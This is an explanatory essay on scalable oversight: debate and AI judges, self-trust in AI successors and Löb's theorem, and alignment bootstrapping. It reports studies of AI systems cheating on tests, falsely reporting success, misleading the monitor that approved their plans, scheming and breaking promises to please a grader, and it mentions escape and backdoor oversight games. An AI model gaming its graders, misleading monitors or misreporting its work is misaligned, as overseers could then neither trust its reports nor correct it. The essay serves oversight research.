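*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates how well weaker models can oversee stronger ones in four games. It measures general ability with Elo ratings, a chess system in which a player rated 400 points below an opponent is expected to win about one game in 11. It then calculates the overseer's chance of success across a 400-point gap, allowing for intermediate models that oversee one another.

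| Game | What the overseer must do | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a hidden opponent through discussion | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot sabotage in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulation | 9.4% |

Debate has by far the highest estimated success rate, but a judge who picked sides at random would succeed 50% of the time, whereas random play almost never wins the other games. The estimated success rates fall as the gap grows, and debate's approaches 50%, so a user would learn almost nothing from a verdict across a very large gap.

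More encouragingly, stronger debaters were no better at fooling judges, and stronger judges were more accurate. The debaters' extra skill may have helped the honest side as much as the dishonest one. These estimates come from trends fitted to results from simple games between older models, and they assume that the debaters don't cooperate to deceive the judge.

### When the judge is an AI

People can't judge millions of training debates, so developers will probably use AI judges for most of them. People then have to trust the judge model instead of the debaters. This can be an improvement if the judge only has to answer small questions, because people can check a sample of its answers. But in most of the experiments above, the judge had to assess a whole debate.

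AI judges can be poor at weighing arguments. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to about 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) found that 14 AI judges rejected wrong answers about 13 percentage points less often when the answers came with a plausible explanation. Deliberately persuasive explanations had no greater effect on average, so a debater could mislead a judge without trying to.

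Adding more AI judges may not help, because similar checkers add little to one another. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three was only 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge.

Kenton and his co-authors could tell that their judge was being fooled only because they knew the right answers. On questions without known answers, a model that won more debates might be getting more accurate or just more persuasive. Developers could mix in questions they can answer, but a judge that did well on those might still be fooled on the rest.

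### When there is nothing to look up

The debate about the accounts ended with a payment that the judge could look up. A debate about whether a contract is fair may end with whether one clause is fair, which the judge can answer only with an opinion. Debate can then show what this judge thinks after hearing the arguments, but not whether that opinion is correct. The result is still useful if the judge's values are the right ones to apply.

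Some judgements also don't split neatly into parts. Every clause in a contract may be acceptable by itself while the contract as a whole favours one side. Irving and colleagues say that debate handles many pieces of evidence well when they combine in a way as simple as addition, but may not do so in general. They suggest letting debaters argue that a question is too hard to answer, and asking judges for their opinion after each statement. If the last statement still changes the judge's mind, the debate hasn't settled the question.

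Even the debate about the training filter could end this way if Alice replies that reworded questions don't count. The engineer can't look up whether they do, because the original instruction didn't specify.

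## Do incompleteness theorems stop an AI from certifying its equal?

Developers might ask one AI to prove that another, equally capable AI is safe, instead of relying on a judge weaker than the debaters. Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems don't make this impossible, though people often object that they do. The theorems imply that a consistent formal theory can't prove that everything it proves is true. This is a problem for an AI that will approve a successor only on the basis of a proof, but one AI can still prove a good deal about another of equal ability.

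### Gödel's second theorem and Löb's theorem

A formal theory consists of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them. It is consistent if it never proves a contradiction, such as 0 = 1. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, published in 1931, applies to any theory T that has axioms a computer can list and enough arithmetic to prove basic facts about its own proofs. If T is consistent, T can't prove its own consistency.

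Such a proof would be worth little anyway, because an inconsistent theory proves every statement, including the statement that it is consistent.

In 1955 Martin Löb published a more general result: if a proof system T proves the sentence "If T proves P, then P", then T also proves P. Mathematicians who rely on T would accept that sentence even when P is an unsolved conjecture. But T can't prove that it is reliable about a statement "except when it already knows the answer", as *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) puts it.

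The proof uses a self-referential sentence L, constructed so that T proves L equivalent to "If T proves L, then P". The proof also assumes that T proves "If T proves P, then P".

1. If T proves L, then T also proves the equivalent sentence, "If T proves L, then P". T can confirm its own proofs, so it proves "T proves L" as well. From these two sentences, T proves P.
2. Step 1 uses only simple facts about proofs, which are themselves theorems of T. So T proves "If T proves L, then T proves P".
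3. Combined with the assumption, this means that T proves "If T proves L, then P".
4. That sentence is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
5. By step 1, T proves P.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the case of Löb's theorem where P is 0 = 1. Since 0 = 1 is false, "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" means that T never proves 0 = 1, so T is consistent. If T proved its own consistency, it would therefore also prove 0 = 1.

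### An AI that acts only on proofs

Suppose an AI controls the valves in a chemical plant and changes a setting only if it finds a proof in theory T that the change is safe. It is considering handing control to a faster AI that follows the same rule and uses the same theory. An engineer who trusts T would see no problem with the handover.

The first AI can read its successor's code and prove that the successor will make a change only if T proves the change safe. To conclude that the changes will be safe, it must also prove that if T proves a change safe, then the change is safe. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this about a given change only if T proves that the change is safe. To approve the successor for all changes, the AI would therefore need to prove that every possible change is safe, including opening all the valves at once.

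Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this the Löbian obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013). *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes an AI that departs from a default policy only if it can prove that the alternative is at least as good. To approve a successor of the same design this way, the AI would have to prove that the successor's default is the worst of all possible policies. The paper shows that the obstacle also affects the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for an AI that rewrites its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is beneficial.

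A forum reply, *Here's a concrete way you could try to get stable self-modification*, points out that the AI can't approve even an obviously safe successor, such as a copy of itself. This is the obstacle, rather than the fact that any method requiring proofs will reject some safe changes that have no proof.

The AI could approve the successor if it could predict each change and prove it safe in advance, but then it would hardly need the successor. The makers of the chess computer Deep Blue couldn't predict its moves either. *Vingean reflection* explains that they trusted it to try to win because they understood how it searched for moves. Researchers call this kind of reasoning Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, though the term names the problem more than a solution to it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where much of this work took place, announced a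 paper by Fallenstein and Soares in *New report* (2015) on making such reasoning reliable for AI that improves itself.

No current AI system acts only on proofs in a fixed theory, and Fallenstein and Soares concede that their model is unrealistic. They defend it by arguing that an AI that needed very high confidence in its successor's code would probably use formal logic, and that similar problems appear in systems that use probabilities instead of proofs.

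### Successors that trust less

The simplest way around the obstacle is for each generation to use a weaker theory than the last. Let T0 be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. T1 adds axioms stating that whatever T0 proves is true, T2 adds the same for T1, and so on. An AI that uses T7 can then approve a successor that uses T6, because T7 includes axioms stating that whatever T6 proves is true. After seven handovers, the latest AI uses T0 and can't approve another successor in this way.

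Developers could start with a much higher number, but every decision would use up a level. Fallenstein and Soares count even leaving the code unchanged as a rewrite, since the AI still has to trust what it will do next. At one decision a second, a million levels would last less than 12 days. Someone also has to accept the first and strongest theory, which no weaker theory in the chain can justify.

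Fallenstein also found an infinite sequence of true theories in which each can prove that certain kinds of statements are true if the next theory proves them, so the handovers never have to stop. These are statements such as "The pressure stays below the limit at every future moment", which a computer could check up to any given moment. They include many safety requirements, but not a promise that something will eventually happen.

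### The button that nobody presses

Guarantees that something will eventually happen cause a separate problem, the procrastination paradox. Suppose an AI's goal is for a button to be pressed at some point, no matter when. Each second, it can press the button or wait. If it trusts its own future reasoning, it can argue that in the next second it will either press the button or have proved that the button will be pressed later. Either way the button gets pressed, so it can wait. The same argument works every second, so the AI never presses the button.

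An AI that uses plain ZFC avoids this paradox because it can't trust its future proofs, so it can't justify waiting and presses the button. The Löbian obstacle therefore has a benefit, and any solution has to remove the obstacle without bringing back the paradox. According to *a simple model of the loebstacle*, this is difficult because the strongest fixes make the theory inconsistent and weaker ones can allow endless delay.

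At least one proposal seems to avoid both problems. *Vingean Reflection*, a post on open questions in the field, reports that "model polymorphism" solves the paradox. In this approach, the AI proves an action safe for some number of further steps without specifying the number. Ramana Kumar, whose team tried to build a simple version in a proof assistant, called it a massive undertaking in an interview for *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI* (Creighton, 2019). The team built much of the necessary groundwork but not a working agent.

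### Giving up certainty, arithmetic or action

Another proposal gives up exactness. In 2013 Paul Christiano and others showed that a system could assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities and be right about them to any desired precision, but not exactly. Consider the sentence "The system gives this sentence a probability below 50%". Suppose the system had exact information about its own probabilities. If it gave the sentence 40%, the sentence would be true and the system would have to give it 100%. If it gave it 60%, the sentence would be false and the system would have to give it 0%. Christiano's system avoids the contradiction by giving the sentence exactly 50% and remaining uncertain whether that probability is below 50%. However, Fallenstein and Soares report that the system is still open to the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

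Scott Garrabrant and others went further in 2016 with logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. In the long run, a logical inductor trusts its later self. If it assumes that it will later be more than 90% sure of a statement, then under that assumption it is already at least about 90% sure. Kumar told Creighton that this might solve the problem. However, the guarantee sets no limit on how long this takes, and the known algorithm is far too slow to use.

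The logician Dan Willard weakened the arithmetic instead. Willard's theories can't prove that every two whole numbers have a product, which is the kind of fact Gödel's argument relies on to describe long proofs. This weakness lets the theories prove their own consistency, at least for certain styles of proof. But an AI that couldn't assume multiplication always gives a result would struggle to verify ordinary software. The AI in the plant also needs more than consistency, since a consistent theory can still prove some false statements.

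*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) considers letting the successor prove theorems but not act. The first AI then only has to decide whether to accept each result, instead of approving in advance everything the successor might conclude. This is a reasonable way to use a powerful theorem prover, but it loses much of the benefit of a faster successor because the first AI still has to authorise every action.

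### What an AI can still prove about its equal

An AI's ability is separate from the logical strength of the theory it accepts. Two AIs can use the same axioms even if one is a thousand times faster. A short program that only prints theorems of T7 is logically stronger than an AI that accepts only T6, even if the AI is far more capable. Each AI in a chain can therefore accept a weaker theory than the AI before it without being less capable.

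An AI can prove many things even about a successor that uses the same theory. Suppose the successor's code contains no command that reaches valve 7. The first AI can prove from the code that the successor will never open valve 7, whatever theorems the successor accepts. Löb's theorem matters only when the argument for safety depends on the successor's conclusions being true.

Checking a particular proof doesn't require a proof that the whole theory is sound. ZFC has infinitely many axioms, but any one proof uses only finitely many, and *Formalizing the presumption of independence* notes that ZFC can prove any finite set of its own axioms consistent. If ZFC is consistent, though, it can't prove the general statement that every such set is consistent.

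In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin (2026) describes a self-modifying program that accepts a change only if a separate kernel has checked a proof about that change. Anyone, including a language model, may propose one. One example is an interpreter for a small programming language. A change may give meaning to expressions that had none, but may not alter existing results. The interpreter accepted a change that made "(2 3 4)" mean 2 × 3 × 4, and "(+ 1 2)" still gave 3. It rejected a change that would have doubled every numerical result. The program never has to prove that the kernel's logic is sound, and users have to trust the kernel on other grounds.

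A stronger theory can also prove a checker's logic sound. Kumar and others used the proof assistant HOL4 to prove that the rules of another, HOL Light, never lead from true statements to false ones, and their work contributed to the verified checker Candle. Both assistants use essentially the same higher-order logic, so the proof needed an extra assumption, that a sufficiently rich universe of sets exists. Someone who doubts the logic has at least as much reason to doubt that assumption. But such a proof can still expose a mistake in the rules, which is more likely than a contradiction in set theory.

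People can also trust a theory on evidence short of proof. Mathematicians have used ZFC for about a century without finding a contradiction, and most regard that as good evidence that there isn't one. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) applies a similar standard to successors, requiring only approximate trust over a limited period. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* suggests that a method for making estimates from incomplete arguments could trust itself, since Löb's theorem doesn't seem to apply to it. Nobody can test this idea yet, because it isn't clear enough how such a method would work.

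### Programs in general and particular programs

Two results about computer programs raise similar worries. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly decide, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually halt. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this to any property of what a program computes that some programs have and others lack, such as always returning an even number. Rice's theorem shows that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has such a property.

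Both results rule out a single method that works for all programs, but they still allow proofs about particular programs. A program consisting of "return 4" clearly halts and returns an even number. Engineers can also write programs so that proofs are easy, for example by giving every loop a fixed maximum number of repetitions. The compression library that AI agents verified in Lean shows that such proofs are possible for useful software.

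Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, apply the same reasoning to an automated gate that decides whether an AI may update itself. They prove that no gate that always reaches a decision can accept every real improvement and nothing else. Their proof constructs an update that runs the gate on itself, then answers a test question wrongly if the gate accepts it and correctly if the gate rejects it. Making the gate random or secret doesn't remove this limit, although secrecy makes such an update harder for an attacker to find.

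A gate can still avoid every bad update by requiring a proof of improvement in a sound theory, but it will then miss infinitely many real improvements. It could also run a limited number of proposals, each within a time limit, and measure what they achieve. The self-referring trick then fails, because an update that ran the whole gate would run out of time.

But a time limit can hide a loss of ability. Suppose an AI can solve ten tasks, but none within the limit, so it scores 0. Each update makes one slow solution fast enough to count and breaks another slow one. After five updates, the AI's score has risen to 5, but it can solve only five tasks instead of ten. Moser and colleagues recommend occasional tests with a longer limit, which would reveal the loss. Their example doesn't depend on self-reference or a dishonest AI, so it is probably a better guide to what can go wrong in practice than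 their impossibility theorem.

They add that their theorems don't cover a gate that consults a person. This doesn't show that people would judge updates better.

### Does undecidability make the regress endless?

Yampolskiy described the regress of checkers informally. Gumbau Mezquita tries to turn it into a theorem in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026). On this account, only another AGI can adequately supervise an AGI, and every AGI rewrites itself. By a version of Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide whether a safe system will still be safe after its next rewrite. Each supervisor's safety is therefore as uncertain as that of the system it supervises, and adding more layers of supervision cannot provide a certified guarantee.

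The claim that a supervisor must be an AGI rests on Turing-completeness, the ability to carry out any computation given enough time and memory. Gumbau Mezquita argues that a supervisor needs this ability to represent everything an AGI might do. But nearly every programming language has it, and so do many programs that nobody would call intelligent. A simple proof checker, which always halts, doesn't even need it to check proofs about programs that might run forever.

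The theorem also assumes that every supervisor keeps rewriting itself. Gumbau Mezquita says a supervisor must do so to audit an AGI, but the supporting argument concerns only Turing-completeness. Developers can freeze a checker and replace it only after examining the new version.

Even if both assumptions were true, the conclusion wouldn't follow for any particular tower. Rice's theorem rules out an algorithm that gives the right answer for every program, but someone may still be able to prove whether one particular supervisor will work after its next rewrite. Gumbau Mezquita infers from the lack of a method that works for all supervisors that no supervisor can be certified.

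Gumbau Mezquita also proves that a system can pass a check at every stage while always misbehaving somewhere. The proof applies only to checkers that look at a finite number of the system's outputs. A checker that reads code can establish that "return 4" gives 4 on every input without running the code.

Some of the paper's practical warnings are still right. A certificate for one version of a system doesn't automatically apply to the next. If the new version starts work before its check has finished, it runs uncertified until then. Every finite tower of checkers has a top checker that no other checker in the tower has examined. These problems don't depend on undecidability, and people can handle the first two by pausing the system after each change until the check is complete.

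### Systems built to halt

In 2025 Melo and others proposed avoiding undecidability by building AI systems that always halt. Gumbau Mezquita replies by citing Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem, which implies that no algorithm can certify a safety property across all possible finite hardware configurations. But a developer usually has to certify only one design, and Gumbau Mezquita agrees that an algorithm can do this for any single finite system.

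The stronger objection is that the algorithm may take far too long. Chess is finite, so a computer could in principle work out perfect play, but it has roughly 10⁴⁴ positions, too many to search in full.

Halting is also easy to achieve and doesn't make a system safe. A timer that stops a program after one second guarantees that it halts, but the program could open every valve in the plant within that second. Language models typically do a fixed amount of calculation for each word or part of a word, and developers can limit the length of their answers, so the halting problem doesn't prevent anyone from certifying a chatbot. The larger difficulties are the number of possible inputs and the lack of an exact specification. Melo and colleagues' proposal helps most if developers also build the system from parts whose behaviour they can prove.

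### Can people prove what a trusted AI can't?

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove that no AI can be accurate, be trusted and have human-level reasoning all at once. An AI is *accurate* if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may say "don't know". It is *trusted* if people assume that it is accurate. It has *human-level reasoning* if it can solve every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

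A simple example is a program that asks the AI whether this same program always halts. If the AI answers yes, the program runs forever. If it gives any other answer, the program halts at once. An accurate AI therefore can't answer yes, so the program halts. People who trust the AI can prove this, but the AI can't say so.

The proof is correct, but the people's advantage comes from assuming that the AI is accurate. They have proved only that the program halts if the AI is accurate, and an AI that could give conditional answers could prove that too. If the AI is inaccurate and answers yes, the program runs forever and the people are wrong. A second AI that trusted the first could reach the same conclusion as the people.

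The same limit applies to people. Suppose a program waits for Alice's opinion and runs for ever if she says that it will halt. Alice can't correctly say that it will halt, but a bystander who knows that she never makes false claims can. Few people would conclude that Alice lacks human-level reasoning. Panigrahy and Sharan say that their result depends on strict definitions and that looser versions of the three properties may be compatible. They don't claim that people can out-reason every AI.

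Allowing some errors doesn't remove the limit completely. A similar result has been proved for an AI that gives probabilities, where about 70% of the programs it gives a 70% chance of halting do halt. In practice, an AI that answers "don't know" to a question designed around its own answer is still useful. A person or another AI can settle that question, and the first AI's other answers are no less reliable.

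### Checking an interpretation of the rules

*NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification* (Young, 2025) is about how long a check takes, not whether it is possible. The check is an AI confirming that it has interpreted its own rules correctly. Suppose the rules are to be helpful, be honest and protect privacy. "Helpful" could mean doing what users ask or serving their best interests, and "honest" and "privacy" also have two possible meanings each. Some combinations conflict. For example, an AI that must do whatever users ask may need a record of the conversation, which one meaning of "privacy" forbids. With three terms there are eight combinations to check, and each extra term doubles the number.

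Young proves that finding a consistent combination is NP-complete, and so as hard as 3-SAT, the logic problem that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is about. Young infers that an AI that answers complex questions about its rules within seconds can't have checked them completely, because such problems typically take exponential time in the worst case. This inference was already weak, because the worst case is little evidence of how long a particular set of rules takes to check. For example, thirty terms give about a billion combinations, which an ordinary computer can search quickly. The refutation of the hypothesis in October 2026 weakened the inference further, although no known method is fast in every case.

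Because the problem is NP-complete, a proposed combination can also be checked for consistency quickly, so an untrusted AI can do the searching. But the original question was whether the AI had interpreted its rules correctly. Several combinations may be consistent, and the check doesn't show which one the rules' writer intended.

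## Can each generation of AI vouch for the next?

The logical obstacle to self-trust affects an AI that won't approve a successor without a proof. Developers who plan to hand safety research to AI expect it to rely on experiments and judgement instead. Under their plan, called alignment bootstrapping, each generation of AI would help make the next one behave as its developers intend, then help assess whether this has worked.

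### From Agent 0 to Agent 2

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes and then criticises a typical version of the plan. People first confirm that an existing AI, Agent 0, isn't scheming, which means covertly pursuing a hidden goal. Many copies of Agent 0 then work with human researchers on ways to align Agent 1. They finish with an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that Agent 1 isn't scheming. If the estimate is high enough, the developer puts Agent 1 to work helping to align and assess Agent 2.

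People do less of the work with each generation. At first they choose the research directions and weigh the evidence, while the agents write code and run experiments. Later the agents propose directions and draft the assessments, and people act more like a funding body reviewing the research it funds.

The main argument for the plan is lack of time. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith argues that if AI speeds up the development of more capable AI while safety still depends on slow, scarce human researchers, those researchers probably won't keep up. Carlsmith's first target, taken from Jan Leike, is an AI as good at alignment research as the best human experts. Aligning it should be no harder than aligning a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person. So if people could align a superintelligence unaided, they could also align this AI first and then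 have its help aligning the superintelligence.

Leike, then at OpenAI, told the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours that "evaluation is easier than generation" for many tasks, including alignment research. Supporters also point out that Agent 1 doesn't have to be perfect. If the alternative is for people to supervise research they can no longer follow, handing that research to Agent 1 improves safety as long as Agent 1 is more competent and more trustworthy than they are.

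The plan also relies on small gaps between generations. Suppose a developer who jumps straight to a much more capable AI has a 10% chance of missing a fatal flaw. Ten smaller steps, each with a 1% chance, carry a total risk of about 9.6%, which is hardly better. But if the risk shrinks faster than the gap, so that each step has a 0.1% chance, the total is about 1%. Supporters have some reason to expect this, because tests that work on one generation should mostly work on a similar one, and each generation may repair small faults before they grow. But nobody has measured how the risk depends on the gap. A flawed Agent 3 may also approve a flawed Agent 4.

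Leike is still optimistic. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he lists worrying behaviour, such as cheating on tests and lying, in early models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning, but writes that the problem "increasingly looks solvable".

### How the plan could fail without scheming

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute assume for the sake of argument that no agent sabotages the research. They argue that a convincing safety assessment could still be badly wrong, even if every person and agent who worked on it was trying to get it right.

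The first premise is that a useful assessment must be calibrated as well as reassuring. If developers rate many agents as 99% likely to be safe, about 99% of those agents should be safe.

The second premise is that producing such an assessment involves tasks that people are bad at supervising. Some tasks, such as proving a theorem, have a clear test of success. Others, such as saying whether a photo shows a bus, have no clear test but are still easy to judge. The difficult tasks have no clear test, and people's judgement of them is systematically flawed. One example is deciding how much can be learned about a future AI from indirect evidence. Researchers can't safely give a powerful AI the chance to cause a catastrophe and see what it does, so they rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models.

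The third premise is that people will find errors in AI research harder to spot than errors in human research. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons:

- Training on people's approval leaves the errors that reviewers are least likely to notice.
- Agents make mistakes that a person wouldn't, so reviewers don't look for them. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test that it is being tested.
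- Agents share weights, training data and training methods, so their errors are more alike than those of separate people.
- Agents produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry and can't easily see how the results depend on one another.
- Aligning a very capable AI may require arguments that no person can follow.

The last premise is that developers can't rely on correcting their errors later. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the ether, and later experiments and theory corrected them. But a mistaken safety assessment could lead a developer to release a dangerous AI before anyone finds the mistake.

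Today's models make errors on difficult work. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests on impossible programming tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models that oversell their work and play down problems, mostly on larger or harder tasks. But people caught these errors, so the examples don't show that AI errors are harder to catch than human ones. The experiments on approval and on correlated mistakes give some support to the first and third reasons. The other three, about unfamiliar mistakes, the volume of research and arguments that nobody can follow, are mostly predictions.

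The premise about correcting errors is most convincing for the last steps of the plan. Early agents can do less damage, so developers can learn from some mistakes with them. However, *Preparing for Automated Alignment* warns that early successes could make people complacent and leave little margin for error if the method suddenly fails.

### Ten papers with one hidden assumption

An assessment can also be wrong even when every study behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers by one generation of agents, each with evidence that the next generation isn't scheming. All ten assume the same theory of what drives a model's behaviour, so anyone who treats them as ten independent pieces of evidence will be far too confident.

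Suppose that before reading the papers, a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that Agent 1 is scheming. Every paper will be reassuring if Agent 1 isn't scheming, and each has a 50% chance of being reassuring if it is. If the papers were independent, ten reassuring ones would lower the developer's estimate to about 0.02%.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, and that if it is, all ten papers will be reassuring whether or not Agent 1 is scheming. The chance of scheming is then about 2.5%, roughly a hundred times higher. Another thousand papers based on the same theory would hardly lower it. Research that cut the chance of the theory being wrong from 10% to 2% would lower the chance of scheming to about 0.5%, but before doing that research, the developer would have to notice that all the papers depended on the theory.

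As with similar checkers, low correlations between pairs of papers don't rule out a weakness they all share. The correlations can also change suddenly. If a new agent learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that assumed this was impossible would become unreliable at the same time.

A developer could ask an agent to pick a few key papers so that people have fewer connections to trace, but would then have to trust the agent's choice. Bowkis and colleagues say debate doesn't solve the problem either, because existing methods have no good way to combine probabilities that depend on one another.

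### When a benchmark decides

One possible reply is to give automated researchers problems where a test, rather than a person's opinion, determines whether a solution works. Chen, Wen and Kirchner tried this on ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and leaking private information, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Anthropic, August 2026).

For each kind, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a way to train a small model, and wrote a short paper on it. After a monitor approved the code, the agent trained the model for about half an hour, and a separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks. The agents could see one another's results but not the test questions.

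The score measured how much of the gap between the model's original performance and perfect performance the training closed. The best methods closed from 26% of the gap, for flattery, to 96%, for cheating on the stated goal of a task. For all ten kinds, the top method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never been told about, which is good evidence that they weren't just exploiting quirks of the tests they could see. When agents worked towards only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over in this way.

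Twenty-eight safety researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the ten problems, and the agents' best method also beat the best human idea on all seven. But the comparison favored the agents, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

One experiment came close to alignment bootstrapping. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet 5. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5's best attempt, which used only about 2,400 examples, had closed 65% of the safety gap. The Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released after full alignment training had closed 72%.

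### Who checks the benchmark?

People checked only a sample of each benchmark. Chen and colleagues inspected about 25 questions and 25 model responses before accepting a benchmark, and the benchmarks averaged about 200 questions. Fixed rules scored some of the answers, but language models judged others.

The researchers also tested the best methods with Petri, a tool in which one AI invents situations that might provoke bad behaviour and another judges the response. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did both jobs. The methods did well in almost all of these audits, which is useful evidence because the agents hadn't been trying to improve their audit scores. In the experiment with Sonnet 5, however, the agent was trying to improve its Petri score, so the 65% figure shows that it learned to do well on the audit but is weaker evidence about behaviour the audit didn't cover.

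The check for lost abilities could also rule out a collapse but not a substantial loss. It rejected a method only if a model's score fell by more than about 11 to 13 percentage points on a test of knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. The winning methods made all ten models worse at following instructions, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases.

The agents might also cheat. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts, and Opus 4.8 reviewed them. In 26, the agent had resubmitted the same model hoping for a luckier score, and in eight it had tried to mislead the monitor that approved its plans. None of the flagged attempts became a winning method. But the agents were also based on Opus 4.8, and the 39 flagged attempts don't include any cheating that went undetected.

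These results don't contradict Bowkis and colleagues, whose argument is about tasks without a reliable test. Chen and colleagues accept this limit. Their results show that AI can already do useful alignment research when people know what to measure, but not that it can decide what to measure.

### Models that learn to please their grader

Even a good test may not show why a model passes it. A model whose goal is to do what its developers intend and one whose goal is a high score will behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell them apart in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*.

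Researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI for deception, trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that its grader rewarded finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies then faced a task they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

| Version of OpenAI's o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
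|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version mostly did what it believed the grader wanted, even when that meant going against the company's leadership. Both versions came from a training run to improve abilities, without safety training, so the figures don't show how the released o3 would behave. The increase during training is still worrying, because developers are using more of this kind of training.

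A model that has learned to please graders could undermine alignment bootstrapping without secretly planning to. If Agent 1 is such a model, it may do well on every safety test and then write the assessment of Agent 2 that its reviewers would most like to read. Training it to stop a particular bad behaviour might only teach it that graders dislike that behaviour. Nobody knows what it would do on work that no one could grade.

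### From problems people can check to problems they can't

Critics of the plan ask how people who can't tell good alignment arguments from bad ones could justifiably trust an AI's arguments. If a company's reviewers always prefer arguments that its current methods are safe, an AI trained on their preferences will learn to produce such arguments, whether or not the methods are safe.

Supporters reply that people can train the AI on problems with answers they can check, instead of on those arguments, and hope that careful, honest reasoning carries over to the rest. They could also reward the AI for revising its views sensibly when it sees new evidence, instead of for agreeing with what people currently believe.

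Carlsmith compares this with two ways of judging a textbook on string theory, a difficult branch of physics. A reader can try to follow the claims or ask how reliable the authors and review process are. The second approach may work for an AI whose arguments are too hard to judge directly, if its behaviour on other tasks is a good guide to its reliability.

Nobody can measure this carry-over directly on the hard tasks, since that would require knowing the answers. Carlsmith suggests an indirect test with three levels of difficulty, where people can check the AI's work on the first two. People train an AI on level 1 and see how well it does on level 2. If it does well, that is some evidence that it will also do well on level 3.

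The step from level 2 to level 3 differs from the previous one because people can no longer check the answers. An AI that has learned to please graders may notice this and behave differently. A better test would use level 2 problems that seem uncheckable to the AI but whose answers the testers know. The testers should check how often the AI is right, and also whether it admits uncertainty and reports its own mistakes. If its honesty declined steadily as the problems became harder or seemed less checkable, they would have good reason not to rely on it at level 3. Redwood Research's observations suggest that current models might do badly on such a test.

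Carlsmith is most hopeful about research that experiments can test, and thinks AI could use it to improve the methods for checking everything else. Carlsmith is more worried about work that people can judge only by thinking and arguing, and accepts that combining the evidence for a safety assessment is partly this kind of work. The plan is circular if developers need AI to do a lot of this work before they have an AI they can trust with it, so the disagreement with Bowkis and colleagues is largely about how much they need.

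### Tests with known answers

Researchers have proposed several ways to test AI on difficult judgements where someone knows the answer.

One way to test whether people can check AI work beyond their own expertise is to use problems that only experts can judge. Carlsmith suggests asking physicists who don't know string theory to reproduce recent results in it with an AI's help. String theorists would then mark the answers. If the physicists often accepted wrong results, people would probably do no better with alignment research that was beyond them. A good result would be less conclusive, because string theory results can be checked against mathematics and much alignment research can't.

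Another approach is to use research that people finished after the AI's training data ended, so the AI can't have memorised the outcome. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving an agent the notes, drafts and code from partway through such a project, then comparing its next steps with those of the human researchers. But few projects are recent enough to test the newest model, and an older model that could be tested on more of them may not behave the same way. Testers could also ask agents to forecast sets of related events that happened after their training data ended, which would show whether the agents allow for shared causes when they combine evidence.

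A third proposal is to plant errors. One team has an AI hide mistakes in a collection of research papers, and another team tries to find them with AI help. The most valuable mistakes would be in the connections between papers, such as an assumption that ten of them share, because most reviewers would look for faults in one paper at a time. Carlsmith suggests doing the same with subtly bad philosophical arguments, which are closer to reasoning that experiments can't test.

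All of these tests depend on people knowing the right answers, which will get harder as AI does more of the research. By the time developers want to test Agent 5, Agents 1 to 4 may have produced most of the recent results, and someone will first have to work out which of those results are correct.
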